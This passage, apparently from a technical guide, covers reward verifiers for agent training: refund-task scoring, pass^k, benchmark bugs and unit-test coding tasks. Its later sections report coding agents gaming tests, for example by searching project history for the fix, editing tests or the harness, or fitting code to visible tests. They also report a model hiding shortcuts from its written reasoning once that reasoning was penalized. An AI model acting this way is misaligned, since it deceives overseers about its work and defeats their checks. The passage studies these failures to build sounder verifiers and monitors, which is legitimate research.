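Comparing the entire final state catches changes that nobody thought to forbid. If the agent refunds the jacket correctly but also edits the customer's address, the fingerprints differ. But only one final state counts as right, so Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions to allow only one outcome. The limits in the brief for order 481 serve the same purpose. If the customer would accept either a refund or store credit, an agent could arrange the one that the verifier doesn't accept and score 0. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the verifier accept any valid outcome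 when there are several.

The check on messages is cruder, because it only searches for required pieces of text. For order 481, it might look for "80", which would accept "I can't refund the $80" and "you'll get $180" but reject "eighty dollars". Zhu and colleagues also warn about agents that pass by listing every possible answer. They found that problems with string matching inflated scores by 5.2% on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites.

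### Listing the conditions for order 481

A verifier can instead test several conditions and require all of them to hold. Yuan and colleagues do this in their generated environments:

R = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_J.

Each v is a small program that returns 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. It can read the trajectory as well as the final state, so it can check the order of events. An unwanted change goes undetected if no condition covers it, so the list should include a condition that nothing else changed.

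The table applies five conditions to three attempts at order 481. In attempt A, the agent checks the stock, offers the refund, gets the customer's agreement, then makes the refund. In attempt B, it refunds the jacket as soon as it sees that size M is out of stock, then tells the customer, who is happy with the refund. In attempt C, it offers to put the money on the customer's credit card, and the customer agrees.

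| Condition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jacket is marked as refunded | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The gift card has received exactly $80 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The belt is still marked as delivered | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No other record has changed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The customer explicitly agreed to this refund before the agent made it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward from comparing databases only** | **1** | **1** | **0** |
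| **Reward from all five conditions** | **1** | **0** | **0** |

Attempt B breaks the consent rule but passes a check of the database alone. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their own reward has this weakness: it gives full marks to a return made without the customer's confirmation. Attempt C shows that consent doesn't excuse breaking a different rule.

Averaging the conditions instead of multiplying them would score B at 0.8 and C at 0.6. But an agent that did nothing would also score 0.6, because the belt and the other records would be unchanged and there would be no refund needing consent. Multiplication avoids rewarding inaction, but it gives zero to an attempt that nearly succeeded as well as to a useless one.

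The consent condition is the hardest to program. Code can find the refund call and the customer's last message before it, but searching that message for "yes" would wrongly accept "yes, it's too big". Deciding whether "fine, if that's quickest" is explicit consent requires interpreting language, usually with a language model.

Violations of this kind are common even in attempts with full marks. *AgentPex*, a tool presented in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), found at least one procedural violation in 48 (83%) of 58 τ²-bench conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect reward. The violations range from missing confirmations to skipping a required tool, and not all are as serious as an unauthorized refund. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a right result reached by a wrong procedure a "corrupt success", and scores compliance with the rules separately from the result, the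 cost and the quality of the conversation. Separate scores are useful for diagnosis, but in training, a rule that the agent must never break should be one of the factors multiplied together to give the reward.

### When the customer can change things too

In some service tasks, the customer has to do part of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom company where the simulated customer has a mock phone and 30 tools for inspecting or changing it. The customer can turn off airplane mode, for example, or take out the SIM card and put it back. The agent can see and edit the company's records but can't touch the phone. The state therefore includes two databases, and the agent has to get the customer to change the one for the phone.

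τ²-bench offers five kinds of check:

- comparing the database with the expected one;
- assertions about the final state, such as "the phone is connected";
- searching the agent's messages for required information;
- statements in ordinary language about what happened in the conversation;
- checking that the attempt includes every call in the reference solution.

The last of these rejects an agent that finds another valid solution. The telecom tasks use only assertions, which allow different ways of fixing the phone but miss side effects they don't test for. An agent that sold the customer an unnecessary data top-up would still pass unless an assertion checked for it.

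Barres and colleagues generate these tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with functions that create it, tool calls that fix it and assertions that test the result. Combining faults from 15 groups produces 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. Software confirms that each task's problem remains until every fix has been made and that the assertions then hold, so an agent can't pass by doing nothing.

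This setup also makes the agent's score depend more on communication. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points lower when it had to guide the customer than when it had all the tools itself, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. A builder can use the same comparison to tell whether an agent doesn't know the solution or can't explain it.

Customer tools could also make consent easier to verify. If the customer with order 481 had an "approve refund" button, pressing it could record the item, amount, card and time. The verifier could then use ordinary code to compare that record with the refund. But this only makes sense if the real shop has such a button. Otherwise, the agent would learn to rely on a step that real customers can't take.

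### Measuring reliability with pass^k

A single success doesn't show that an agent is reliable. A shop wants every customer with the same problem to get the right result, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals p^k. When p is 80%, the chance that eight attempts all succeed is only about 17%.

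This measure is easily confused with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, pass@8 is over 99.999%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight solutions and keep one that works, but a customer usually gets only one attempt.

To estimate pass^k, developers run each task n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes c. The estimate is

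pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. If 8 of 10 attempts succeed, for instance, the estimate for k = 2 is 28/45, or about 62%. Simply squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, and this shortcut is too high on average, because lucky runs raise it more than unlucky runs lower it.

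With k = 8, the same ten attempts give an estimate of 1/45, or about 2%, whereas an agent whose true success rate is 80% has about a 17% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The formula is right on average, but its estimate from ten attempts at a single task is very imprecise. Builders therefore need many tasks, and preferably more attempts at each.

The average success rate across tasks isn't enough to calculate pass^k. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half. Its average is 80%, but its pass^8 is about 51%, because it never fails the easy half. An agent that is unreliable on every task can have the same average as one that has trouble only with particular tasks, but the two need different training data.

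### When people disagree with the reward

The judgments of people who played τ-bench customers for Zhou and colleagues often differed from the reward. They judged 70.6% of zero-reward conversations successful, compared with about 67% of full-reward ones. Ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were also nearly the same for both groups of conversations.

The reward was much more reliable for correct refusals. Participants could report that a task had failed because of a policy that the agent clearly explained, and 81% of the conversations they described this way had a reward of 1. If the full-reward conversations that people didn't judge successful include these refusals, part of the disagreement is only about whether a correct refusal counts as success. The association between reward and judgment was still weak when Zhou and colleagues treated refusals as a third category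 (Cramér's V of 0.168, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one).

People's judgments wouldn't necessarily make a better reward than a check of the final state. Participants can't see the database, and if they depart from their instructions, an agent can satisfy them and still leave the database in the wrong state. When a participant's judgment disagrees with the final-state score, someone has to read the conversation to find out whether the agent, the participant or the expected answer was wrong.

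### Errors in tasks and scoring code

Sometimes the expected answer is wrong, or an agent can reach it without skill. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned empty responses. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks. The empty responses passed because some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the same as the original. Training on such tasks with this reward would teach an agent that doing nothing is often rewarded, so refusal tasks need evidence beyond the final state.

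Other tasks have outright mistakes. Princeton HAL, a Princeton University project that evaluates agents, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks on its *Benchmark* page. They include wrong answer keys, contradictions with the service rules, ambiguous descriptions, and requests that are impossible because they refer to dates that have already passed. Princeton HAL now bases its main results on the other 26 tasks.

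The benchmark's makers have corrected tasks too. For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues simulated each task and had reviewers look for missing details, excessive detail and multiple valid solutions. According to *Τ bench*, a reference page on systems-analysis.ru, the maintainers released a version with further corrections, τ³-bench, in March 2026. Anyone comparing scores should therefore check which version each comes from.

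Scores can be wrong even after a benchmark's tasks are corrected. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes Gao and Zhou's audit of 300 completed τ³-bench retail attempts, which found 24 where the reward disagreed with the recorded actions. Gao and Zhou report a benchmark score as a range instead of a single number. If the evidence shows that P of N attempts succeeded and is insufficient to judge U others, the range runs from P/N to (P + U)/N.

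Chen also measured the effect of a bug that others had reported in τ-bench's scoring code. To calculate the expected result, the code resets the agent's environment and runs the reference solution there, but it doesn't restore the agent's final state afterwards. The first score is unaffected because the code takes a fingerprint of the agent's final state before the reset. But any other program that then scores the attempt is scoring the reference solution instead of the agent's work. In 4,320 attempts scored this way, the apparent success rate was 94.3%. Replaying the agents' tool calls in a clean database reduced it to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent ranked first.

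The same code can also contaminate training data by adding the reference actions to the record of the agent's actions. Chen cites a report that found reference actions at the end of 1,523 of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the full reference solution appeared even though the agent had made no tool calls. A builder who used such records as demonstrations would be training a model on the reference actions.

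A simple test for the scoring bug is to score a failed attempt twice and check that the results match. Calculating the expected state in a separate copy of the environment, as τ²-bench does, is even safer. Even then, a replay can differ from the original attempt if a tool's reply depends on the current time, which is another reason to give the environment its own clock.

### When the simulated customer causes the failure

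An agent can fail even when the expected answer is correct, because the simulated customer departs from its brief. Suppose the agent offers to refund the jacket to the gift card, and the customer replies, "Yes, and the belt too, please." The agent confirms the new request and refunds both items. It has followed every service rule, but its reward is 0 because the expected final state doesn't include a refund for the belt.

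Barres and colleagues had two reviewers read each of a set of conversations, and found that the simulator made the task impossible to complete in 12% of retail conversations, 13% of airline conversations and 6% of telecom conversations. Such errors can lower pass^k just as the agent's own mistakes can. If they occurred independently in 12% of attempts, even a perfect agent would succeed only 88% of the time, and its pass^8 would be about 36%.

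The verifier can reduce this problem by checking the customer's messages against the brief before it scores the agent. As with crashes, the builder should discard only the failures that the agent didn't cause. If the agent pressured the customer into accepting the wrong refund, the attempt should still count as a failure.

### Combining code with a language model

Scoring with code alone can be too rigid when an environment has bugs or a task has several acceptable results. The Agent World Model pipeline of Wang and colleagues therefore uses code to gather evidence and a language model to judge the result. For each task, a program compares the database before and after the attempt and extracts the relevant differences. GPT-5 then reads these differences along with the trajectory and classifies the attempt as completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error. The reward is 1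 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partially completed one, and 0 for either kind of error. A badly formatted tool call ends the attempt immediately with a reward of −1.

Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with each type of verifier and tested them on τ²-bench. The figures are success rates on a single attempt:

| Model size | Language model only | Code only | Code and language model |
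|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 15.7% | 14.9% | 22.6% |
| 8 billion | 26.4% | 29.6% | 33.5% |
| 14 billion | 31.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

The combination was best in every case, and the judge cost only about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 attempts. However, the environments were generated and many had bugs, which put code alone at a disadvantage. The benefit could be smaller in a shop with a carefully tested database and checks.

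The drawback of using a model as the judge is that the same attempt can get different rewards. Wang and colleagues had three models judge 100 attempts five times each. GPT-5.1's verdict on whether the task was complete varied for 9.2% of the attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's for 18.0% and Qwen3.5's for 23.7%. A judge that gives the same verdict all five times can still be wrong. And because the reward depends on the model's judgment, an agent might earn it by persuasively describing a refund that it never made.

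*One Success Isn't Reliability* uses a stricter combination, in which the language model decides less. It checks the database field by field, including for side effects such as a duplicate support ticket. In 30 cases, it supplements this check with a yes-or-no question about the agent's final response, to cover a requirement that the database can't show.

This is the better approach for order 481. Code can check the first four conditions, and a language model can judge only whether the customer agreed to this refund before the agent made it. The language model could then overturn a pass but not a failure. It could still miss an unauthorized refund or reject valid consent, but no argument by the agent could earn a reward for leaving the database in the wrong state. Mistakes in the code's expected answer would remain, so someone still needs to read a sample of failures.

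### Inferring the state without a database

Building a reliable backend can take a lot of work. AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) avoids building a backend by having language models simulate the tools as well as the user. Another model, the state tracker, reads the conversation and tool replies and writes down what the database would contain, called the proxy state. A judge compares the final proxy state and the agent's behavior with what was expected, then decides whether the agent completed the task and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated user was at fault.

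Chuang and colleagues at PayPal report over 90% agreement between their judges and people across three kinds of judgment. In a sample of 50 conversations, two experts and the judge all agreed 94.7% of the time on whether the tools' output contained invented information, and equally often on whether the user's messages did. They all agreed only 82.7% of the time on whether the agent had completed the task, which is the judgment that determines the reward. Some of those disagreements may have been between the two experts, so the judge's own error rate could be below 17.3%. In a separate check of 50 individual state updates, the tracker was right 92% of the time.

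The scores also depend on which models do the simulating and judging. One agent's success rate fell from 65.6% to 53.8% when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the original GPT-5-family judge and the simulators' settings were changed. The five agents kept the same order in all three configurations that Chuang and colleagues tried, so the method seems better suited to comparing agents than to measuring how often one succeeds. The method can also select useful training examples. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts raised an agent's score from 65.6% to 77.3%, and its score also rose under the other two configurations.

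Proxy states lose more verifiability than the hybrid method does. In Agent World Model, a real database still records which card received the money, even if the judge misreads it. With a proxy state, the only evidence is one model's simulated tool reply and another model's interpretation of it. If the simulated refund tool replies only "refund successful", the tracker may record that the money went to the gift card, because that was the original payment method. The agent would then pass even if it had asked for a refund to the credit card. Chuang and colleagues use "verifiable" to mean that people can inspect the structured evidence behind a verdict, which is a weaker standard than running a check on a real state.

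A proxy state, like other imitated software, is best suited to early trials. Before using it as a reward, the builder should have people label a few hundred attempts and measure separately how often the judge accepts failures and how often it rejects successes.

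## Scoring code with unit tests

When an agent edits software, a verifier can check the final files by running the program. It can't compare them with one correct version, because programmers can fix the same bug in many ways. A unit test is a short piece of code that calls part of a program and checks the result, and many established projects have hundreds of them. Environment builders have turned these tests, together with the bug fixes they accompanied, into hundreds of thousands of training tasks. However, programmers wrote the tests to check fixes they already understood, not to grade an agent that earns a reward for passing.

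### How a past fix becomes a task

Suppose the refund tool in the invented shop once had a bug. When a customer returned one item, the code credited the price of the whole order, so refunding the jacket from order 481 put $100 on the gift card instead of $80. An employee reported the problem on the project's issue tracker. A programmer then submitted a pull request, a proposed set of changes for colleagues to review, which corrected the calculation and added a test. A builder can make a task from this record in five steps:

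1. Restore the project's files to the version just before the fix.
2. Split the pull request into the fix and its tests. The fix becomes the reference solution, which the agent never sees.
3. Build a container, an isolated environment with the right versions of the programming language and libraries.
4. Run the tests without the fix and again with it, and note which results change.
5. Give the agent the old files and the issue report. When it finishes, run the tests on its version.

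The fourth step shows what each test is good for:

| Test | Without the fix | With the fix | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the jacket; the card must hold $80 | fails | passes | Fail-to-pass: shows that the bug is gone |
| Refund both items; the card must hold $100 | passes | passes | Pass-to-pass: shows that the rest still works |
| Refund the jacket and send a confirmation email | fails | fails | None: the container has no mail server |

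The reward is 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test succeeds, and 0 otherwise. The fourth step therefore checks that doing nothing fails and that a known solution passes. The shop's tasks needed the same two checks.

SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, made this format the standard way to test coding agents. It also included about 19,000 training tasks, but they lacked working containers, so an agent's solutions couldn't be scored. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built the first training collection that combined real issues with containers and tests. They found 64,689 candidate tasks in 358 Python projects. Old software is slow to set up because each version depends on particular versions of other software, so they limited themselves to 11 projects. Setup took about 200 hours of human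 work, and it took 10,000 processor-core hours to check that each reference fix passed more tests than the original code. The final collection has 2,438 tasks, nearly a third of them from the data library pandas.

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 491 successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a small part of this collection. The fine-tuned model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. The main limit was the cost of running the stronger models, not the number of tasks.

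### Building tasks without people

Later collections use agents for the setup. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from 33.3 million GitHub pull requests, filtered them to about a million, and produced 807,693 tasks from 52,960 projects. At SWE-Gym's rate of about five minutes of human work per task, that many would have taken about 66,000 hours.

The building agent has a command line and two switches, one to apply the reference fix and one to remove it. It installs the software and writes a script that must fail on the old version and pass on the fixed one. If either result is wrong, the agent tries again, for up to 100 turns. On a separate set of pull requests, this loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

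A script can meet this requirement without testing anything. For example, it could search the refund code for a line that appears only in the reference fix. That would tell the two versions apart, but it would also reject every other correct fix and accept a program that contains the line but doesn't run. Chen and colleagues therefore have a model read each script and reject those that only inspect the text. In a comparison on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 85.0% of the time if such scripts counted and 77.8% if they didn't, so about one in twelve of its apparently working verifiers only inspected the text. A smaller model that Chen and colleagues had trained for the job did slightly better on the stricter measure (78.4%) and was cheaper to run. It was much less successful with C and C++ projects (57.5%) than with Python (85.4%).

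They also used the tasks for training. After a model imitated 500,000 successful attempts, its score rose from 50.3% to over 61% on SWE-bench Verified and from about 31% to over 46% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on the multilingual test from about 32% to 42%.

Zhipu AI built a smaller collection for its GLM-5 model, with over 10,000 environments from thousands of projects in nine programming languages (*GLM-5*, 2026). Testing tools print their results in different formats, so a language model writes code to read each project's test output. The software can then sort the tests into fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass.

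Builders can also create the bugs or the tests themselves. SWE-smith (John Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts bugs into working code. In the shop, it might change the refund calculation from the item's price to the order's total, which would make an existing test fail. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts from ordinary code changes, generates tests for them and works backwards to a task description. This method needs no written issue or existing tests, and it produced more than 8,100 tasks. Chen and colleagues argue that synthetic tasks miss some of the complexity of real problems, which is plausible, since a real issue report often describes a symptom far from its cause. When a bug is inserted, the builder knows exactly what is broken, but the original working code is usually still public, so the agent may be able to look up the answer.

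### Coding with a simulated user

An issue report usually contains more detail than a programmer's request to a coding agent. Real users also react to what the agent produces. A study cited in *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) found that users pushed back on the agent's work in 41% of their turns in recorded coding sessions. *SWE-DIVE* also describes Ambig-SWE, a 2025 benchmark that gives the agent an ambiguous request and lets it ask questions. In the shop, the request might be "refunds are wrong", and the agent would have to find out that the problem affects only partial refunds.

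Brehme and colleagues' own simulated user plays one of three roles. The expert nitpicker asks for small, precise corrections, the vague requester leaves most decisions to the agent, and the mind changer reverses course partway through. The simulator sees the original task, the reference solution and every change the agent makes, while a second model checks that its messages fit the role and the task. The project's original tests score the result. In a pilot, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 11 tasks under four conditions:

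| | Written task only | Expert nitpicker | Mind changer | Vague requester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all the fail-to-pass tests | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Broke at least one pass-to-pass test | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Fully solved | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Eleven tasks are too few to compare the roles, but the second row suggests that conversations give an agent more chances to break something, which makes pass-to-pass tests especially important. In one case, the vague requester asked whether a correct one-line fix covered every situation, and the agent responded with a rewrite that broke ten tests.

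This design has two problems for training. The simulator has access to the reference solution and may reveal it. In one of the published conversations, the nitpicker told the agent almost exactly which line of code to write, so an agent trained with this user could learn to draw out the answer. The original tests also limit how far the user can change their mind, because if the mind changer wanted a different result, an agent that complied would fail the tests. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) describes a user who holds back requirements and reveals them through feedback. The original verifier still determines success, so broken code can't pass just because the user approves it.

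Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) base the simulated users in *SWE-Together* on real ones. From 11,260 recorded sessions, they kept 109 in which they could restore the project, identify the user's goal and observe an outcome. After each of the agent's turns, the simulator reads a summary and speaks only if the situation matches one in which the original user spoke. Four annotators who compared simulated and real sessions mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

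For this kind of task, Wu and colleagues found fixed tests inadequate as the final score. Some tests required details the user had never asked for, and others didn't cover requirements that came up later in the session. They therefore have a model write a weighted list of goals for each task before any agent attempts it, and a judge checks the finished code against the list with the help of the tests. This method is also imperfect. Only 73 of the 93 reference solutions they could score passed, partly because some goals concerned the process, such as explaining the change to the user, which no finished code can satisfy.

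They also count how often the user has to correct the agent:

corrections + 0.2 × nudges,

where a nudge only hints that something is wrong. The averages ranged from 1.38 per session for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.17 for MiniMax-2.7, and across seven models, those that solved more tasks needed fewer corrections. Two agents that pass the same tests can demand very different amounts of the user's time, so this number is worth recording even if it doesn't enter the reward. Builders who compare simulators in this way should give them equal information. In the comparison in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), all the simulators run on the same model, and the one from SWE-INTERACT loses its usual ability to inspect the code.

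### What wrong tests do to training

A verifier based on tests can make both kinds of error. Suppose the test for the refund bug returns only the jacket, which is the first item in the order. A patch that always credits the price of the first item would refund $80 for the belt but still pass, which is a false positive. Suppose instead that the test calls a helper function by the name the original programmer chose, and that name does not appear in the issue report. An agent that fixes the bug but chooses another name would fail, which is a false negative.

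Even moderate error rates can spoil much of the reward. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and really solves the task in 200 of them. The tests reject 10% of the right solutions, leaving 180, and accept 10% of the 800 wrong ones, which adds 80. Of the 260 rewarded attempts, about 31% are wrong. In general, for a true solve rate p, a false positive rate a and a false negative rate b,

wrong share of rewarded attempts = (1 − p)a / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a].

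The table keeps false negatives at 10% and varies the rest:

| True solve rate | Wrong share with 10% false positives | Wrong share with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 17% |
| 20% | 31% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 80% | 3% | 0.3% |

The problem is worst on hard tasks because they produce many wrong attempts that might pass the tests. Reducing false negatives, which are correct attempts that fail the tests, helps little. At a 20% solve rate, cutting the false negative rate from 10% to 1% lowers the share of passing attempts that are wrong only from 31% to 29%.

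The damage depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on rewarded attempts would teach the model to imitate that 31% along with the rest. Reinforcement learning is less affected if the errors are random. Right attempts would still earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1, a gap of 0.8 instead of 1, so training would still favor the right ones. But test errors are usually systematic. The first-item patch passes the jacket test every time, so once the agent finds it, training reinforces it as strongly as a real fix.

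A systematic false negative mostly wastes computing power. If a test requires a name that nobody would guess, every attempt scores 0 and the agent learns nothing. GLM-5's developers discard attempts that end in a container crash. If more than half of the group remains, they repeat valid attempts to fill the gaps; otherwise, they drop the whole group.

These errors can remain even after people check the tasks. Wu and colleagues recount that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding that many of the remaining tasks had tests that rejected working solutions or required behavior the description didn't specify.

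### Finding tasks with bad tests

The Qwen team at Alibaba built an agent to judge task quality. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the agent explores the container, runs commands and reads the tests, then decides whether the task description is clear enough to work from and whether the tests check what the description asks for. The team compared the agent's answers with human labels. In this table, a positive answer means that the task is good. Precision is the share of the agent's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of good tasks that the agent recognizes.

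| Version of the judge | Clear description: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes by Qwen-Max | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| The same, with example judgments | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| The same, with examples and the reference fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

Judging the tests is harder than judging the description, because the judge has to work out what behavior the tests cover. Even when the judge is given the most information, about 24% of the test suites it approves don't match the description. That percentage would change in a collection with a different share of good tasks. The judge can raise the average quality of a large collection, but its approval doesn't guarantee that any single task is good.

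In reinforcement learning with an internal Qwen model, filtering the training tasks with this judge still improved results on SWE-Bench Multilingual and the harder SWE-Bench Pro, while results on SWE-bench Verified were similar. The team also found far more low-quality tasks among those a model never solved than among those it often solved, so here too, some tasks that look difficult are actually broken.

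*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi's developers look for bad tests by examining real attempts. A coding agent tries each task four times. An auditing agent then reads the task description, tests, reference fix and all four attempts. It decides for itself what a correct solution requires and flags every attempt where its verdict differs from the reward. This could expose the first-item patch, which someone reading only the test might not think of. But four attempts are a small sample. If the tests wrongly accept one attempt in ten, four attempts have only a 34% chance of including such a case.

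They also run the tests eight times before and after the reference fix, and require the same results each time. This catches flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on identical code. The check works well for very unstable tests, but a test that fails at random in 10% of runs still has a 43% chance of passing eight times in a row. During training, the builder can look for the remaining flaky tests by scoring some finished attempts twice.

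Tests also treat all passing code as equally good. When Xiaomi's developers trained a model without grading the quality of passing solutions, its code increasingly hid errors, weakened input checks and added branches just in case some test needed them. This raises the chance of passing hidden tests but makes the software harder to maintain. For some tasks they therefore use

R = R_test × S_solution × S_behavior,

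where the first factor is the ordinary 0 or 1, and an agent scores the other two from a checklist for that task. For the other coding tasks, a grader compares the attempts in a group and gives the better passing solutions more credit.

### Passing without solving the task

An agent can also pass by getting hold of the answer or interfering with the test. The Qwen team reviewed attempts from training and sorted the suspicious behavior into seven types. One attempt can include several of them:

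| Behavior | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Changing the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Writing a patch around how the verifier works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving the published solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
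| Looking up related fixes elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

The team had already removed later versions from the projects' histories and cut network access for tasks that didn't need it. It interprets the low success rates in the middle of the table as a sign that such protections made those shortcuts less useful. The rates could also be low because agents may tamper mainly when they are stuck on a hard task. Comparing attempts at the same task with and without the shortcut would help separate the two explanations. Retrieving the published solution was clearly associated with success, and preparing the container can't fully prevent it if the task needs a network connection.

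*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) studied what models do when no answer is available. Eight models from Chinese developers, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, attempted 20 hard tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects, three times each. The container had no network access and no trace of later versions, and the models could read files but not change them. Nearly every model still searched for the answer. They usually tried to do the work honestly first. When they got stuck, they searched the project's history, then its internal storage, and finally the rest of the file system. One model reasoned that because benchmarks often copy a project at an old version, the fix might still be somewhere in the copy.

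The models differed widely. MiniMax-M3.1 Flash searched for the answer in nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7's only flagged action in those ten was inspecting installed packages in one task, which Gui considers ordinary work for that task. The same was true of Claude Opus 4.8 across all 20 tasks. These figures count attempts to find an answer, whether or not they succeeded, and some flagged actions, such as listing installed libraries, can be innocent. The study didn't include GPT or Qwen models.

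Gui concludes that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. Different models used similar sequences of commands, which fits this explanation, but the study didn't vary how models were trained, so it can't confirm the cause. If the explanation is right, a leaky environment does lasting harm, because the habit persists after the leak is gone.

To prevent leaks, Xiaomi's developers delete build logs, caches and compiled files that might contain the solution, keep only the history up to the starting version, restrict network access, and instruct the agent not to retrieve existing fixes. A "hack agent" then tries to cheat in each environment. It found many routes that the developers had never seen in training, so they repaired the environments and ran it again until it found none. Any attempt that a grader confirms as a hack earns zero. With these measures in place,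 confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training run.

That figure may be less reassuring than it looks. MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the smaller of the two models from this training, searched for the answer on four of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks in Gui's study. Gui chose hard tasks and counted a task if the model searched in any of three runs, while Xiaomi counted confirmed hacks across all training attempts, so the two results don't contradict each other. But Gui also cites an audit by the evaluation company Vals AI whose title states that two-thirds of MiMo-V2.6's coding tasks leak the answer. Even when a hack agent finds nothing, it may have missed something, so it makes sense to have another model or another team repeat the search.

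### Penalizing shortcuts

The Qwen team also tried to discourage shortcuts during training. A monitor compares the record of each attempt with a list of suspicious patterns. The record includes the agent's commands, network requests, opened files and final patch. When the monitor finds a match, training penalizes the part of the attempt that involved the shortcut. Agents find new shortcuts as they improve, so after each stage of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of attempts and adds recurring shortcuts to the list.

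The team trained one model with the monitor and one without, then tested both on SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. Averaged over the three, the results were:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, with a shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| All attempts with a shortcut detected | 37.76% | 1.31% |

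A builder who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the wrong model, because the total fell by almost eight points while clean passes rose by twenty. But the first row probably understates what the unmonitored model could do, because the model may have taken shortcuts on some tasks it could have solved without them, and the team counts all of those as failures.

The larger uncertainty is that the same monitor was used in training and defines both measures. If the model learned a shortcut that the monitor misses, successes that relied on it would count as clean. The drop from 28.57% to 0.56% shows that the model stopped doing what the monitor detects, but it may still be cheating in other ways. A stronger test would use a second monitor that played no part in training and run both models in sealed containers where they can't look up the answers. If the monitored model got better at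 solving the tasks, it should keep most of its lead in that test.

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

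The Qwen monitor is less exposed to this problem because it looks for evidence in the agent's actions. A penalty for downloading the published fix applies whether or not the agent announces its plan. The risk is greater if a grader uses the reasoning to decide which attempts earn zero, because the agent can then protect its reward by writing less. Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi's developers also collected cases where the model had planned a shortcut and trained it on versions in which it openly recognizes the mistake and returns to the task. They report that this improved the model's behavior, but they don't say whether it also made the model more likely to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning.

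For the refund bug, a builder could penalize an agent for downloading a newer copy of the shop's code or editing the test that expects $80. The agent's written reasoning is more useful if it doesn't affect the reward. People or a separate monitor can then read it to find shortcuts that aren't obvious from the log of actions. When they find one, the builder can block it in the environment or add the action to the monitor's list, without training the agent to stop writing about it.

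## Turning scores into preference pairs

A database check or a set of unit tests labels each attempt a success or a failure. Supervised fine-tuning imitates only the successes, while preference pairs use both. Each pair contains two responses to the same context, with one marked as better, and training makes the better response more likely relative to the other. The responses can be whole attempts or single decisions within an attempt. Pairs of single decisions identify more precisely what the agent should change, but they can easily be mislabeled by chance, especially when a simulated customer writes half of the conversation.

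### Pairing whole attempts

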